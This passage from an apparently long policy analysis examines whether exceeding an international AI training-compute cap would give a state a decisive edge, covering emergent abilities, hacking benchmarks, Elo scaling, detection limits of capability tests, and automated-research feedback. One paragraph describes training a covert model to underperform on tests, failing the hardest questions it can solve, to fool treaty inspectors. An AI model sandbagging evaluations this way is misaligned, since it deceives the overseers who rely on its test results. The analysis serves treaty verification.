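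Convergence can also come too late to matter. The paper includes an illustrative calculation based on METR's time horizons, with a leader and a meek developer who start level in March 2023. Under its formulas, the gap between their success rates peaks at 34 percentage points for one-hour tasks, in late 2026, and at 47 points for four-hour tasks, more than a year later. The gap closes in the 2030s, which would do little to reassure a government worried about a conflict in the next two years.

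### Abilities that appear suddenly

Premise 6 of SIGNIFICANT, that some gains are decisive, would be easiest to defend if important abilities were absent at the cap and present at, say, three times the cap. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported many such "emergent" abilities, on which models did no better than chance up to some scale and then improved sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct answer can show a jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a hidden skill is z = a × log(s) + b, where s is the model's scale, and a test records a pass when z exceeds a threshold. The score jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale, though the skill grows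 steadily.

Some sudden jumps in capability still appear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions by the probability models gave the correct answer, and performance still began to rise only after loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities on other tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into distinct groups by how well they handled longer numbers, even on a continuous measure. A treaty violator could therefore cross a capability threshold in one training run but not in the next.

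The scoring dispute matters less to a government than to a researcher. For an attacker who benefits only from a complete break-in, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure and the jump is real. Smooth underlying progress would make that jump easier to predict, because a state could measure the underlying skill in small legal models and estimate how much compute beyond the cap it needs. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the report's own example, the jump in models' ability to add large numbers came from asking them to work step by step, which a developer under the cap could also have discovered.

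Hacking is the best recent example. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks, only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. The new ability was narrower than it appears from these results. On a benchmark built on the same browser, Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4 percent of attempts, but in only 4.4 percent once the testers removed the two flaws it exploited most, according to *Section 3*, an online digest of Anthropic's technical report on the model.

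Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It reports less confidence in a jump in the ability to find flaws, which earlier models already did well. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

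In an open race, seven months of general progress gives about as large a lead as a sevenfold excess in compute. The case shows that a lead of that size can be the difference between a model that almost never succeeds and one that often does. It doesn't show what a sevenfold violation would achieve, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the improvement came from compute. Further improvement can also come quickly. A later version of Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

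As a rough calculation, suppose a dangerous ability appears at an unknown training scale, equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic range that includes the cap and spans a factor of a million. The chance that it appears between the cap and the violator's scale is 5 percent if the violator trains at 2x the cap, 8 percent at 3x, 17 percent at 10x and 33 percent at 100x. With ten such abilities at independent scales, the chance of reaching at least one is 40 percent at 2x and 84 percent at 10x. The range and the number of abilities are invented, but they show how a 2x violation can be worrying overall even though it is unlikely to reach any particular ability. Being first would also be temporary, since permitted developers would match a violator at 3x the cap after about seven months if methods improve 5.9x a year.

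### Contests

In a contest the winner may take everything, however narrow the margin. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra compute helps. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, on Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He then rated them with the Elo system used in chess, where a difference in ratings gives the chance of winning:

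chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400)).

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold rise in training compute added about 500 points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for the games Connect Four and Pentago.

| Compute ratio | Lead in Elo points | Win rate from the Elo formula | Win rate in a random-draw model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 150 | 70% | 67% |
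| 3x | 240 | 80% | 75% |
| 10x | 500 | 95% | 91% |
| 100x | 1,000 | 99.7% | 99% |

The last column comes from a toy model, which Jones noticed fits the results. Each unit of compute gives a player one random draw, like one attempt at a task, and the highest draw wins. A player with r times the opponent's compute therefore has odds of r to 1. Repeated games magnify the advantage, so a player who wins two games in three wins a best-of-seven match 83 percent of the time.

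These results weaken premise 4 even though Jones looked for sudden spikes in performance and found none. They also contradict the idea that leads fade, because a player with a fixed multiple of its opponent's compute keeps the same win rate as both improve, until both approach perfect play. Gundlach and colleagues accept that adversarial settings may be an exception to their argument, since an opponent can look for situations that the other model handles badly.

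Conflicts between states differ from Hex in ways that mostly reduce the effect of a training compute advantage. Each side has soldiers, money, intelligence and many other resources besides a model, and a defender can prepare in advance. The weaker side can also let its model think for longer. In Hex, about 15 times as much search during play made up for a tenfold disadvantage in training compute, so 2.3 times as much would offset a 2x disadvantage. Jones's largest runs used only about 10^17 FLOP, and nobody has shown that the same win rates apply to language models. Even if they did, a government with a 2x advantage would expect to lose one contest in three and would be rash to stake a war on it, but its rival would have good reason to respond because its own chances would have fallen from a half to a third.

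### Long tasks

Small gains in reliability multiply when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple case. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, the longest task it completes with probability s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. A model that is right 99 percent of the time completes 69 steps half the time.

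Suppose this is the model at the cap, and that the horizon grows with compute at the elasticity Whitfill and colleagues measured, 0.454. The table shows how well covert models would do on a 500-step task. The column for a constant failure rate uses the formula above.

| Excess ratio | Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Success over 500 steps, constant failure rate | Success over 500 steps, falling failure rate |
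|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (at the cap) | 99.0% | 69 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 2x | 99.3% | 95 | 2.6% | 15% |
| 10x | 99.6% | 197 | 17% | 30% |
| 100x | 99.9% | 560 | 54% | 52% |

If the failure rate is the same at every step, exceeding the compute cap by a factor of 10 improves accuracy on a single step by less than one percentage point but makes success on the whole task 26 times as likely. A benchmark that tests single steps would show almost none of this difference.

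The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. Ord proposed it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) because it fitted METR's data fairly well. Under that assumption, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepting a newer analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. The last column uses that pattern, with success equal to 0.5^((length / horizon)^0.6). A 10x excess then triples the chance of success instead of multiplying it by 26, though the gain in percentage points is about the same.

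Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we can't tell from these success curves whether the risk falls as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or even rising risk, can produce the same curve. In that case the last column describes an average over many tasks, and the steeper gains might still apply to the one task a government cares about.

Experimental results also depart from the simple formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models lasted longer, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Training them to reason fixed this, but making them larger did not. A covert developer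 whose models lacked that training would therefore gain more from adding it than from making the models larger.

Failures accumulate faster than the formula predicts in some tests. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. The formula predicts that it would succeed on 33 percent of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22 percent. Across all ten models, however, average success stopped falling between the long tasks (50.5 percent) and the very long ones (52.1 percent). Small gains do multiply, but how much depends on whether a model can notice and repair its mistakes.

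### A comparison with human ability

A capability gap can also be judged by comparing it to differences between people. Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a tenfold rise in effective compute improves an AI by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. At that rate, a 2x excess adds 0.36 standard deviations and a 100x excess adds 2.4. In a profession of 2 million people, a model equal to the 2,700th best person would rise to about 780th with a 2x excess, 27th with 10x, and above everyone with 100x.

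The estimate rests on thin evidence. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on several exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the model before by about one standard deviation in competitive programming. Comparisons of human brain size with IQ suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold rise, and the forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* implies about 3. The Redwood Research post describes its own figure as having "huge error bars".

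Exams are a poor guide to professional work, and a model's strengths differ from a person's. Greenblatt was also estimating progress after AI has matched the best human researchers, and his estimate may not hold for a model at a low cap. His tenfold gain includes three times as many copies and a 25 percent increase in speed. Better algorithms could provide those, but a larger training run would not, because it usually produces a model that costs more to run. Even if the figure were accurate, the value of the gain would depend on the work. In research the best people achieve far more than the average, so one standard deviation may matter a great deal, especially if the research improves the next model, but it may hardly matter in other work.

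### Caps below the frontier and at it

The strategic value of exceeding the cap by a given factor depends on which models existed before the treaty. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model trained covertly with 10 times the permitted compute would have about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. If the random-draw model applied and methods were equal, the covert model would beat a permitted model ten times out of eleven but lose to Astra a hundred times out of 101. A rival that could still run Astra would have little to fear from the covert model in a direct contest.

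The violator would also be regaining abilities that other states had already studied. Negotiators would know roughly which dangerous abilities appear between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and defenders would have had time to prepare. After Anthropic gave companies early access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws that 21 organizations recorded in their software exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. Epoch AI cautions that some of this increase may reflect greater spending on the search. An attacker can't use those flaws on any system whose owner has installed the repairs.

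Familiarity protects less well against some dangers. Fogelson and colleagues point out that much of the harm from AI help with a biological weapon may come as soon as a model crosses a fixed threshold. A state without access to a pre-treaty model could cross that threshold by cheating, and its rivals' stronger models might not be able to prevent the damage. The number of targets a state can attack at once and the speed of its attacks may also keep increasing after the basic ability is well known.

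The protection wears off as methods improve. If they improve 5.9x a year, a state that kept training at ten times the cap would match Astra about 16 months before permitted developers did, and a state training at 100 times the cap would match it about 31 months before they did. During that time, each new covert model could have abilities that nobody had seen.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP offers no such protection, even at first. The violator's rivals would have no stronger model to use and no experience with the covert model's new abilities, and negotiators could only guess at the thresholds above the cap. Premise 4 is therefore much more likely to hold in the early years of a treaty like the MIRI draft than under a cap at the frontier.

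## The smallest compute difference that tests can detect

If a state declares that a model stayed within the cap, inspectors could test whether the model is too capable for its declared training compute. Whether this works depends on the smallest detectable ratio, which is the lowest ratio of actual to declared compute whose effect on test scores inspectors can distinguish from noise. That ratio is higher when scores are noisier or rise less with added compute.

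### From noise to a ratio

Test scores are noisy partly because a test has a limited number of questions. If a model would correctly answer a fraction p of all possible questions of some kind, its score on n of them has a standard error (the typical size of the error) of √(p(1 − p) / n). With 200 questions and p = 50 percent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points.

A model also chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Extra runs of the same task are of limited help, because the results usually match. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at METR's sets of repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If the runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Once a model has solved a task three times, a fourth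 run adds little information, and testers learn more from a new task.

Testers' choices also add noise. Ho and colleagues warn that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software tools around the model and the inference compute. By the earlier estimates, letting a model think 2.2 to 2.6 times as long makes up for having half the training compute, so an unrecorded difference in thinking time could look like a 2x excess in training compute or hide a real one.

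To compare two models, inspectors combine their standard errors, s1 and s2, into a standard error for the gap, SE = √(s1² + s2²). If they accept a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty, they need a gap of at least 1.645 × SE. An excess ratio r produces a gap of b × log10(r), where b is the compute slope per tenfold rise, so

smallest detectable ratio = 10^(1.645 × SE / b).

The exponent is the noise divided by the slope.

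A similar division converts noise in a benchmark's score into noise in capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model that rises from 140 to 150 ECI points should improve from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the scale, doubling training compute would add about 5.5 percentage points on WeirdML and 14.5 on ARC-AGI. To tell that gain from sampling error, inspectors would need about 440 questions on a test like WeirdML but only 64 on one like ARC-AGI. Using 1.4x the compute would produce about half the gain of using 2x, and sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting the smaller excess would take four times as many questions.

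Steep benchmarks measure ability precisely only over a narrow range. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95 percent determines it only to within 4. If those are standard errors, the benchmark could distinguish two models near 50 percent when their training compute differs by a factor of about 1.6, but two models near 95 percent only when it differs by a factor of about 10. The post warns readers not to trust its exact curves, because it assumes the same noise at every score, and real scores vary less near the extremes.

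### Two models built by the same recipe

The ECI combines many benchmarks, which reduces the noise. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the better-measured models, such as o3, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.6, have 90 percent intervals of about ±1.6 points. The standard error is therefore 0.97 points for each model and 1.4 for the gap between two models, so inspectors would need a gap of 2.3 points to detect a difference. If a tenfold rise in compute adds 9.2 points, the smallest detectable compute ratio is 1.8x. Using the lowest and highest slopes for individual model families instead gives 2.2x and 1.6x.

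A violation of exactly that size would produce a large enough gap only half the time. To catch four out of five violations, the expected gap has to be about 2.5 standard errors, or 3.4 points, which requires an excess of 2.4x. The smallest compute difference that tests can detect between two well-measured models built by the same recipe is therefore roughly 2x.

Many models' scores are less certain. The index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty of their own, and the intervals tend to widen for models that score further from them. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval of about 1.1 points either side, compared with 2.5 for GPT-5.5 and 3.2 for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162. For two models with scores as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's, the smallest detectable compute ratio rises to about 3x.

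Real pairs of models can be even harder to tell apart. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about six times the compute of the middle one and scores 3.5 points higher, but their intervals are so wide that inspectors would need a gap of 4.7 points. The larger of OpenAI's two open models used nine times the compute of the smaller and scores 3.9 points higher, but inspectors would need a gap of 7. From these published intervals alone, an inspector could not rule out that the models in either pair were equally capable.

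This treatment is probably too pessimistic, because the two models share some errors. If the whole scale is stretched slightly too far, for example, both models' scores move in the same direction and the gap between them changes little. The September intervals came from refitting the index to 500 random resamplings of the data. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a method that lets users compare two models directly. This method can't process a perfect score, so Epoch AI replaces 100 percent with 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend partly on that choice.

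Inspectors who had both models could detect smaller differences than a public index can, by giving both models the same questions and tools. They could also have the models compete against each other. If Jones's results for Hex applied to these models, one with twice the compute would win two games in three, and about 25 games would usually be enough to suggest that one model was stronger. The 2x limit reflects the tests people run now, and a larger testing program could lower it.

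### An error that the intervals leave out

Confidence intervals can be too narrow if the formula behind them is wrong. To estimate a time horizon, METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Difficulty rises much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase in length.

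The new curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used. It also moved the estimated horizons of some GPT-4-era models outside METR's 95 percent intervals. This shows that METR's intervals were too narrow for models in the flat stretch, because they allowed for luck in the choice of tasks but not for a wrong curve. Nguyen and Fithian don't publish new intervals, so their work doesn't show how wide the intervals should be. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

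The flat stretch matters for a treaty with a low cap. OpenAI's smaller open model was trained with a little over half of the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and its ECI of 137 corresponds to a horizon of about 23 minutes by Ho and colleagues' formula. If inspectors found that a suspect model had a horizon of 30 minutes when permitted models had 3 minutes, they would infer from Whitfill and colleagues' measured elasticity of 0.454 that it had used about 160 times as much compute, but a much smaller excess could have produced the same jump.

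Inspectors can avoid this mistake by comparing the models' underlying abilities instead of their horizons. The flat stretch exaggerates both the gain from extra compute and the noise, so the ratio of gain to noise hardly changes. When Nguyen and Fithian converted their ability estimates to minutes, the results matched METR's original horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to which model is more capable than to how long a task each can handle.

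### Models from different developers

The 2x limit applies only when both models use equally good methods. Otherwise, the difference in methods adds to the gap or hides it, and better tests don't help.

Microsoft's phi-3-medium and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 2 11B came out about two weeks apart in spring 2024. They have 14 billion and 11 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, which took nearly 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Phi-3-medium scores 121 on the ECI and Falcon 2 scores 109, a gap too large for measurement error to explain. An inspector who assumed equal methods would conclude that Microsoft had used 20 times as much compute. But Microsoft had trained its model partly on text generated by other models, and the training total doesn't include the compute used to generate that text.

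One pair can't show how common such gaps are, but Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models within a single company. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two of a company's models typically differ by a factor of about 8. An inspector who wanted only one false alarm in twenty would then have to ignore any apparent excess below 29x. The 41-fold figure comes from a single exam, and averaging over many tests should reduce the spread, but comparing models from different companies would increase it.

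| Comparison | Standard error of the gap (ECI points) | Gap needed | Smallest detectable ratio | Ratio caught four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, 90% intervals of ±1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8x | 2.4x |
| Same recipe, 90% intervals of ±2.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.4x | 3.8x |
| Same recipe, one test, both models near 95% | 5.7 | 9.3 | 10x | 34x |
| Different recipes, same company | 8.2 | 13.5 | 29x | about 160x |

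Uncertainty about the age of a developer's methods adds another error. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of 1.4 of a reference level, and measured how fast the best scores in each group rose. The median was 0.4 capability units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. At the average slope, a model would need about 11 times the compute to gain 0.4 units. If inspectors think a developer's methods are a year older than they are, a permitted model can therefore look as if it used ten times the allowed compute.

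Some developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks more than others do. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If the permitted models were mostly open-weight and the suspect model was not, this tuning would make the suspect model's lead look smaller than it was.

### Detecting a faster pace of progress

Inspectors could also watch the whole field for a sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested this idea with simulated data. In one example, they generated 600 models spread over ten years and gave each one scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, then rose faster. A program given only the scores reconstructed the capability scale and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. It raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was steep enough compared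 with the slope before it.

With moderate noise, the program detected a doubled pace within two to three months. By then the extra progress was 0.09 to 0.14 units, about the gain from training with 1.7 to 2.3 times the compute. This is close to the limit of roughly 2x for a pair of models. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. An eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one, perhaps because the program has to wait for enough new models in either case.

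False alarms are a serious problem. When the invented data contained no acceleration, the program still reported one 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real acceleration happened in one period out of ten and the program always caught it, fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

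They also ran the program on real scores. It found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just under their threshold of 2, so the program would not have raised an alarm. Later analyses treat the change as real. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90 percent and reports a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

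The cause is harder to establish. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, largely because the dates roughly match, but the first one came out in September 2024, five months after the bend in the ECI. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) doubts that the two measures confirm each other. People choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so a shared flaw could produce a bend in both.

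A treaty violation would be harder to find this way than the simulated acceleration. It would probably be a single jump by one developer while everyone else's pace stayed the same, and that developer's model might never enter the data.

### When companies decide to test again

In their early safety policies, AI companies used growth in effective compute to decide when to repeat a model's safety tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required new tests after any increase of more than 2x. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set the interval at 4x, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for 6x. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies also included a three-month interval, to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

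At the compute slope, these multiples equal about 2.8, 5.5 and 7.2 ECI points. In an open race where effective compute grows 26-fold a year, a company would reach them after roughly 2.5, 5 and 6.5 months. The companies chose them to limit how far a model could get beyond its last test, so they reflect judgments about acceptable risk rather than estimates of what tests can detect. Still, the companies seem to have considered a gain of 2x to 6x large enough to make old results unreliable. This gives SIGNIFICANT some support, though a cautious company would test often even if it expected most such gains to be harmless.

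Later versions loosened or dropped these triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the 4x trigger but extended the interval for improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods to six months, up from three. Google DeepMind dropped its fixed multiple in February 2025, and OpenAI dropped its own in April. By then, reasoning models had shown that a little reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model, which made training compute a poor signal for when to test.

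Anthropic now also monitors the trend in capability itself. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, Anthropic keeps a private version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fits a line with one bend, much as Ho and colleagues did, and compares the slopes on either side. The private scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few results link them.

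### A covert model in front of inspectors

Comparing scores with a cap works only if inspectors can test the right model. A state that trains a covert model has a strong incentive to show them a different one. That declared model would then pass without any manipulation of its scores, however precise the test was.

A state that wanted to use its covert model openly would have to pass it off as a permitted one. It could train the model to do badly on tests. On the two benchmarks that Epoch AI compares, a model at 150 ECI points could score like one at 140, hiding a twelvefold excess of training compute, if it failed about a third of the WeirdML tasks and two thirds of the ARC-AGI puzzles it could solve. If it failed at random, inspectors might notice that it missed easy questions unusually often, so a more careful state would train it to fail the hardest questions it could solve.

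Even cooperative companies withhold a lot. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Someone who relied on published scores would therefore have underestimated the company's progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and foreign inspectors would probably see less than METR did.

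If the covert model stays hidden, other states can observe only its effects, such as a series of network break-ins or an unexpected weapon design. These are even noisier evidence than test scores, because a permitted model could produce the same result with a skilled team, many repeated attempts or a long thinking time.

A lead that everyone can measure can still have several causes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November. That is about 6 points above Epoch AI's September trend for reasoning models, the same gain that 4.5 times the compute would bring. It is also at the upper edge of the range predicted to contain 90 percent of new leading models. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its method that month. The score alone also can't show whether Anthropic used more compute, found better methods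 or was lucky.

Suppose treaty inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has exceeded the cap tenfold. They then find that its model leads a comparable permitted one by 9 points, the lead such a violation should produce. If differences in method are as large as in the last row of the table, this result multiplies the odds of a violation by only about 1.9, and the inspectors should raise their estimate to 17 percent. Adding more test questions would measure the lead more precisely but would barely change that estimate. To learn where the lead came from, inspectors would need evidence about how the developer trained the model, such as records from its chips.

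## Whether a small lead compounds through automated research

Premise 5 of MARGINAL is that a small lead stays small, while premise 7 of SIGNIFICANT is that the lead grows because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Most of the estimates so far assume that a violator and its permitted rivals use equally good methods. But a state with hidden chips can use them to run experiments as well as to train a final model, so its methods might also become better than its rivals'.

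### A model of research

Whitfill and colleagues use an equation that economists often apply to innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of methods, measured by how much they multiply training compute. E is experimental compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Doubling experimental compute therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if some experiments duplicate others. Doubling the quality of methods divides the growth rate by 2^β, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

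Suppose a violator always has R times the experimental compute of its rivals. Its methods improve R^λ times as fast at first, but it also runs out of easy improvements sooner. The two sides eventually improve at the same rate, when E^λ / A^β is equal for both. By then the violator's methods are R^(λ/β) times better. If the violator also trains its final model with R times the compute, its advantage in effective compute is R^(1 + λ/β).

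Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, a lasting 2x compute advantage becomes 3.9x in effective compute, and a 10x advantage becomes about 90x. On the ECI, where a tenfold rise in compute adds 9.2 points, the 2x advantage produces a lead of 5.4 points instead of 2.8, and the 10x advantage produces a lead of 18 points instead of 9. The violator's research nearly doubles its lead in points, but the lead then stops growing.

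Three assumptions raise these figures. The first is that the two sides share no ideas. The violator's advantage falls back toward 2x or 10x if its rivals learn its methods.

These figures also assume enough time for the gap in methods to reach its final size. When compute is growing as fast as it has in recent years, the gap gets halfway there within months. Under a treaty that froze research compute, it would take longer. If methods were improving 5.9x a year when the treaty began, and the pace of research is proportional to compute (λ = 1), a 10x violator's methods would be 3.6 times as good as its rivals' after three months, 6.2 times as good after a year, and eventually 8.9 times as good. A 2x violator's methods would be 1.3 times as good after three months, 1.6 times after a year, and eventually 1.9 times.

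Finally, the equation treats compute as the only input to research. The estimate of 0.95 comes from a version with two inputs, which replaces E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labor and α is about 0.67 at OpenAI. To get the advantage of 3.9x or 90x, the violator therefore needs R times the researchers as well as R times the compute. With equal staff, the exponent on compute falls to 0.95 × 0.33, or about 0.31, and the advantages become about 2.5x and 21x. A covert team would probably have fewer researchers. With ten times the compute but a tenth of the staff, its methods would eventually be half as good as its rivals', and its 10x excess would shrink to less than 5x.

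### When AI systems do the research

Human researchers improve slowly and take decades to train, so a better model does little to change their supply. But better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. SIGNIFICANT depends on this feedback.

To include it, suppose AI systems do all the research, and that a tenfold improvement in methods multiplies their labor by 10^q. If better methods only let the same chips run ten times as many equally good researchers, q is 1. If each researcher also becomes more capable, q is higher. Substituting this labor into the equation makes the growth rate of methods proportional to

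A^(αλq − β)

for a fixed number of chips. Whether the lead stays finite depends on the sign of the exponent. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows. Progress then slows down, and the violator's lead in methods approaches a fixed ratio. If the exponent is zero, both sides' methods improve exponentially, but the violator's improve at a faster rate, so the ratio between them grows forever. If it is positive, progress keeps accelerating.

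With the OpenAI estimates, the exponent turns positive once q exceeds about 1.57. For that to happen, a tenfold improvement in methods would have to multiply research labor by at least 37. Greenblatt estimates that with ten times the effective compute, the extra copies and speed multiply labor by 3.75. The gain in ability would therefore have to make each AI about ten times as productive. That seems high for routine programming but possible for research.

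The table shows the long-run result of each version of the model if the violator keeps its advantage indefinitely. In the last two rows, the violator has R times as many chips both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

| Who does the research | 2x becomes | 10x becomes | Lead at 10x (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with all methods shared | 2x | 10x | 9 |
| People, with equal staff on both sides | 2.5x | 21x | 12 |
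| People, with staff in proportion to compute | 3.9x | 90x | 18 |
| AI systems, q = 1 | 12x | about 4,000x | 33 |
| AI systems, q above 1.57 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The fourth row shows that feedback can greatly enlarge a lead without making it grow forever. This lead also takes much longer to reach its final size than the leads in the rows above. At the same starting pace as before, a 2x advantage would grow to about 5x after one year.

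In the last row, even a small excess of chips can decide whose research takes off first. If q is 2 and methods start out improving 5.9x a year, the equation implies that the permitted developers' methods become infinitely good after about two years, and those of a violator with twice the chips after one. Real progress would run into physical limits long before then, but a year's lead when research takes off could matter more than any gap on a benchmark. An excess of 10 percent would still put the violator two months ahead.

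### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

All of this assumes that extra labor can always make up for a lack of compute. Ideas about training large models usually have to be tested, which takes compute, so a million AI researchers sharing one cluster might spend most of their time waiting for results. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute is the only input, so AI labor cannot drive a runaway process.

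Economists describe partial substitution with a more flexible formula for research effort:

effort = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is close to zero, this behaves like the earlier formula with equal weights on the two inputs. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labor can speed up research only by a limited amount. If compute and labor both start at 1, the maximum speedup is 32x for ρ = −0.2, 5.7x for ρ = −0.4 and 2x for ρ = −1. Small changes in ρ, which nobody can observe directly, therefore make a large difference to how much AI researchers could speed up the field.

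Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop AI-driven research from accelerating, because AI researchers could run smaller and better-chosen experiments. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of a set of pretraining innovations on eight H100s, which gives this argument some support. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions in their study delivered their full benefit only at scale, which is evidence against it.

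Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine whether research labor can replace compute, using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that it could in their basic model, but not in one that allowed for experiments near the frontier growing as AI models grow. Four companies and a decade of steady growth in both inputs don't provide enough variation to choose between the two models.

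The second result would limit the damage to a treaty but not remove it. A shortage of compute would stop a runaway process, but the violator would still have more compute. Once AI labor is so plentiful that only compute matters, the model reduces to its simplest form, in which a lasting 2x advantage becomes 3.9x and a 10x advantage becomes about 90x.

Adding researchers also raises output less than making each researcher proportionally faster. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. Some steps have to wait for others, and people duplicate work. A violator that uses extra chips to run more copies of the same model may therefore gain less than the equations imply, while one whose model thinks faster may gain the full amount.

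### How much of the research AI does now

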